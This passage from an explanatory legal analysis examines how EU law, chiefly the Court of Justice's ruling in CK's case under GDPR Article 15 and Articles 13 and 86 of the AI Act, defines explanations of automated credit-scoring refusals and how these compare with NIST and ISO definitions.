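| Her situation | Estimated risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| As it is | 21% | Refused |
| One late payment instead of two | 13% | Approved |
| 8% of income spent on debts instead of 30% | 14.9% | Approved |
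| 54 months at her address instead of ten | 14.9% | Approved |

This letter would probably satisfy the ruling, though a national court would have to decide. If she made one of the "late" payments on time and a shop recorded it wrongly, the letter also shows her that this error led to the refusal. She can then have the record corrected and contest the decision.

A lender that used a neural network could fill in the same table by rerunning the network with each change. The general procedure would be harder to describe. Describing a surrogate model instead would be easier but risky, because the letter might then set out a procedure that the lender had not applied to the applicant.

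The Court of Justice did not accept trade secrecy as a general excuse for withholding information such as the table, even if it reveals how the lender's program works. It also ruled out an Austrian provision that normally denied access when disclosure would compromise a business secret. A company that claims secrecy must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The applicant might still learn what would have changed her result without seeing the exact weights.

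### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds two duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Such systems include programs that assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, the companies that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. When a bank uses such a system to assess applicants, the person who must be able to interpret the output is the bank's employee, not the applicant, so a manual that only trained staff can follow may be enough.

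Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person affected by a decision can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so an applicant can rely on it if a program refuses a loan by itself. Article 86 matters more when a loan officer reads the program's output and then decides. However, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives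 it relies on it heavily.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 13 will apply to credit scoring and the other uses listed in the act's Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The article is not among the postponed provisions, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the act's general starting date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk are postponed to December 2027. An applicant could argue that Article 86 already covers credit scoring because Annex III lists it, while a lender could reply that no such system is legally high-risk yet. Both readings are defensible,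 so a cautious lender would prepare to answer requests now.

The European Union's amended transition rule exempts high-risk systems from the act if they were already on the market before the postponed rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private lender still using an unchanged program from 2026 could argue that neither article covers it. The GDPR contains no such exemption, so the ruling in CK's case is the firmer basis for a refused applicant today.

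BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that the ruling should also determine what Article 86 means. Both laws use the word "meaningful", and in both an explanation is meant to help people use their other rights. Under the AI Act, these include the right to complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the act. BEUC would require a deployer to disclose the system's purpose, the data it used, how it used them and how it reached the outcome.

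The argument from purpose is persuasive, since a false explanation would not help anyone decide whether to complain. The argument from wording is weaker because Article 86 contains nothing like "actually applied". A lender might try to satisfy it with one sentence about the system's role and another about the applicant's debts. Until a court rules on this, it is reasonable to infer that Article 86 requires accuracy, though it does not expressly say so.

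The texts compare as follows:

| Text | Accuracy | Comprehension | Who has to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's four principles | Required | Required | The intended audience |
| NIST's framework: explainability | Implied | Not stated | Not stated |
| NIST's framework: interpretability | Not stated | Implied | The user |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Implied | Required | Humans |
| Regulation B, as quoted | Required | Not stated | Not stated |
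| GDPR Article 15, after CK's case | Required | Required | The person affected |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Implied | Required | The deployer |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Implied | Required | The person affected |

None of these standards and laws adopts any of the three research definitions unchanged. The GDPR ruling comes closest to combining all three, because it requires a true and understandable account that lets a person see why she got her result.

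### The missing measurements

None of these texts sets a numerical threshold for how closely an explanation must match the system or how many applicants must understand it. Two lenders could therefore send very different letters and both believe in good faith that they had complied.

In 2021, Phillips and colleagues described tests of both meaningfulness and explanation accuracy as work in progress. They called for methods that adapt to different audiences rather than one fixed test. This is sensible for a standards body planning research, but it gives compliance officers no threshold for deciding whether a system passes.

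European regulators have mostly offered guidance. The 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, which the Court of Justice cites, recommend finding simple ways to tell people the rationale or criteria behind a decision, along with "real, tangible examples". The Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, which include Article 13, but it is not required to issue any on Article 86. BEUC has asked for guidelines on Article 86 and warns that without them the right it grants could become "a purely formal obligation".

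In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS, announced that they would publish joint guidelines with the Commission later that year on how the two laws fit together. In June the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a first draft could come soon and the final version by the end of the year. Enforcement has been slow to start. By the summer, only a few member states had notified the Commission of their contact points for supervising the AI Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

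An expert appointed by the Vienna court in CK's case proposed the nearest thing to a measurable test. The expert wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor and the ranges within which different people receive the same value. To let her check this, the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. If the formula reproduced those scores, CK could be fairly confident that it was the one the agency had used.

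The proposal is a good way to test accuracy, but it does little to help comprehension, and the list would contain information about other people. The Court of Justice did not make it a minimum requirement. A company that objected to releasing other people's data would have to give the list to the authority or court, as with trade secrets. An official could then run the expert's check for the applicant, although the judgment does not require this.

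The law differs most from the research in how it treats comprehension. The Court of Justice describes the form an explanation must take, which a judge can assess by reading the lender's letter, but nobody has to find out whether applicants understood it. A lender that wanted better evidence could rerun its program to confirm every "what if" statement in its letters, then show a sample of the letters to ordinary borrowers and ask which changes would have reversed the decision.
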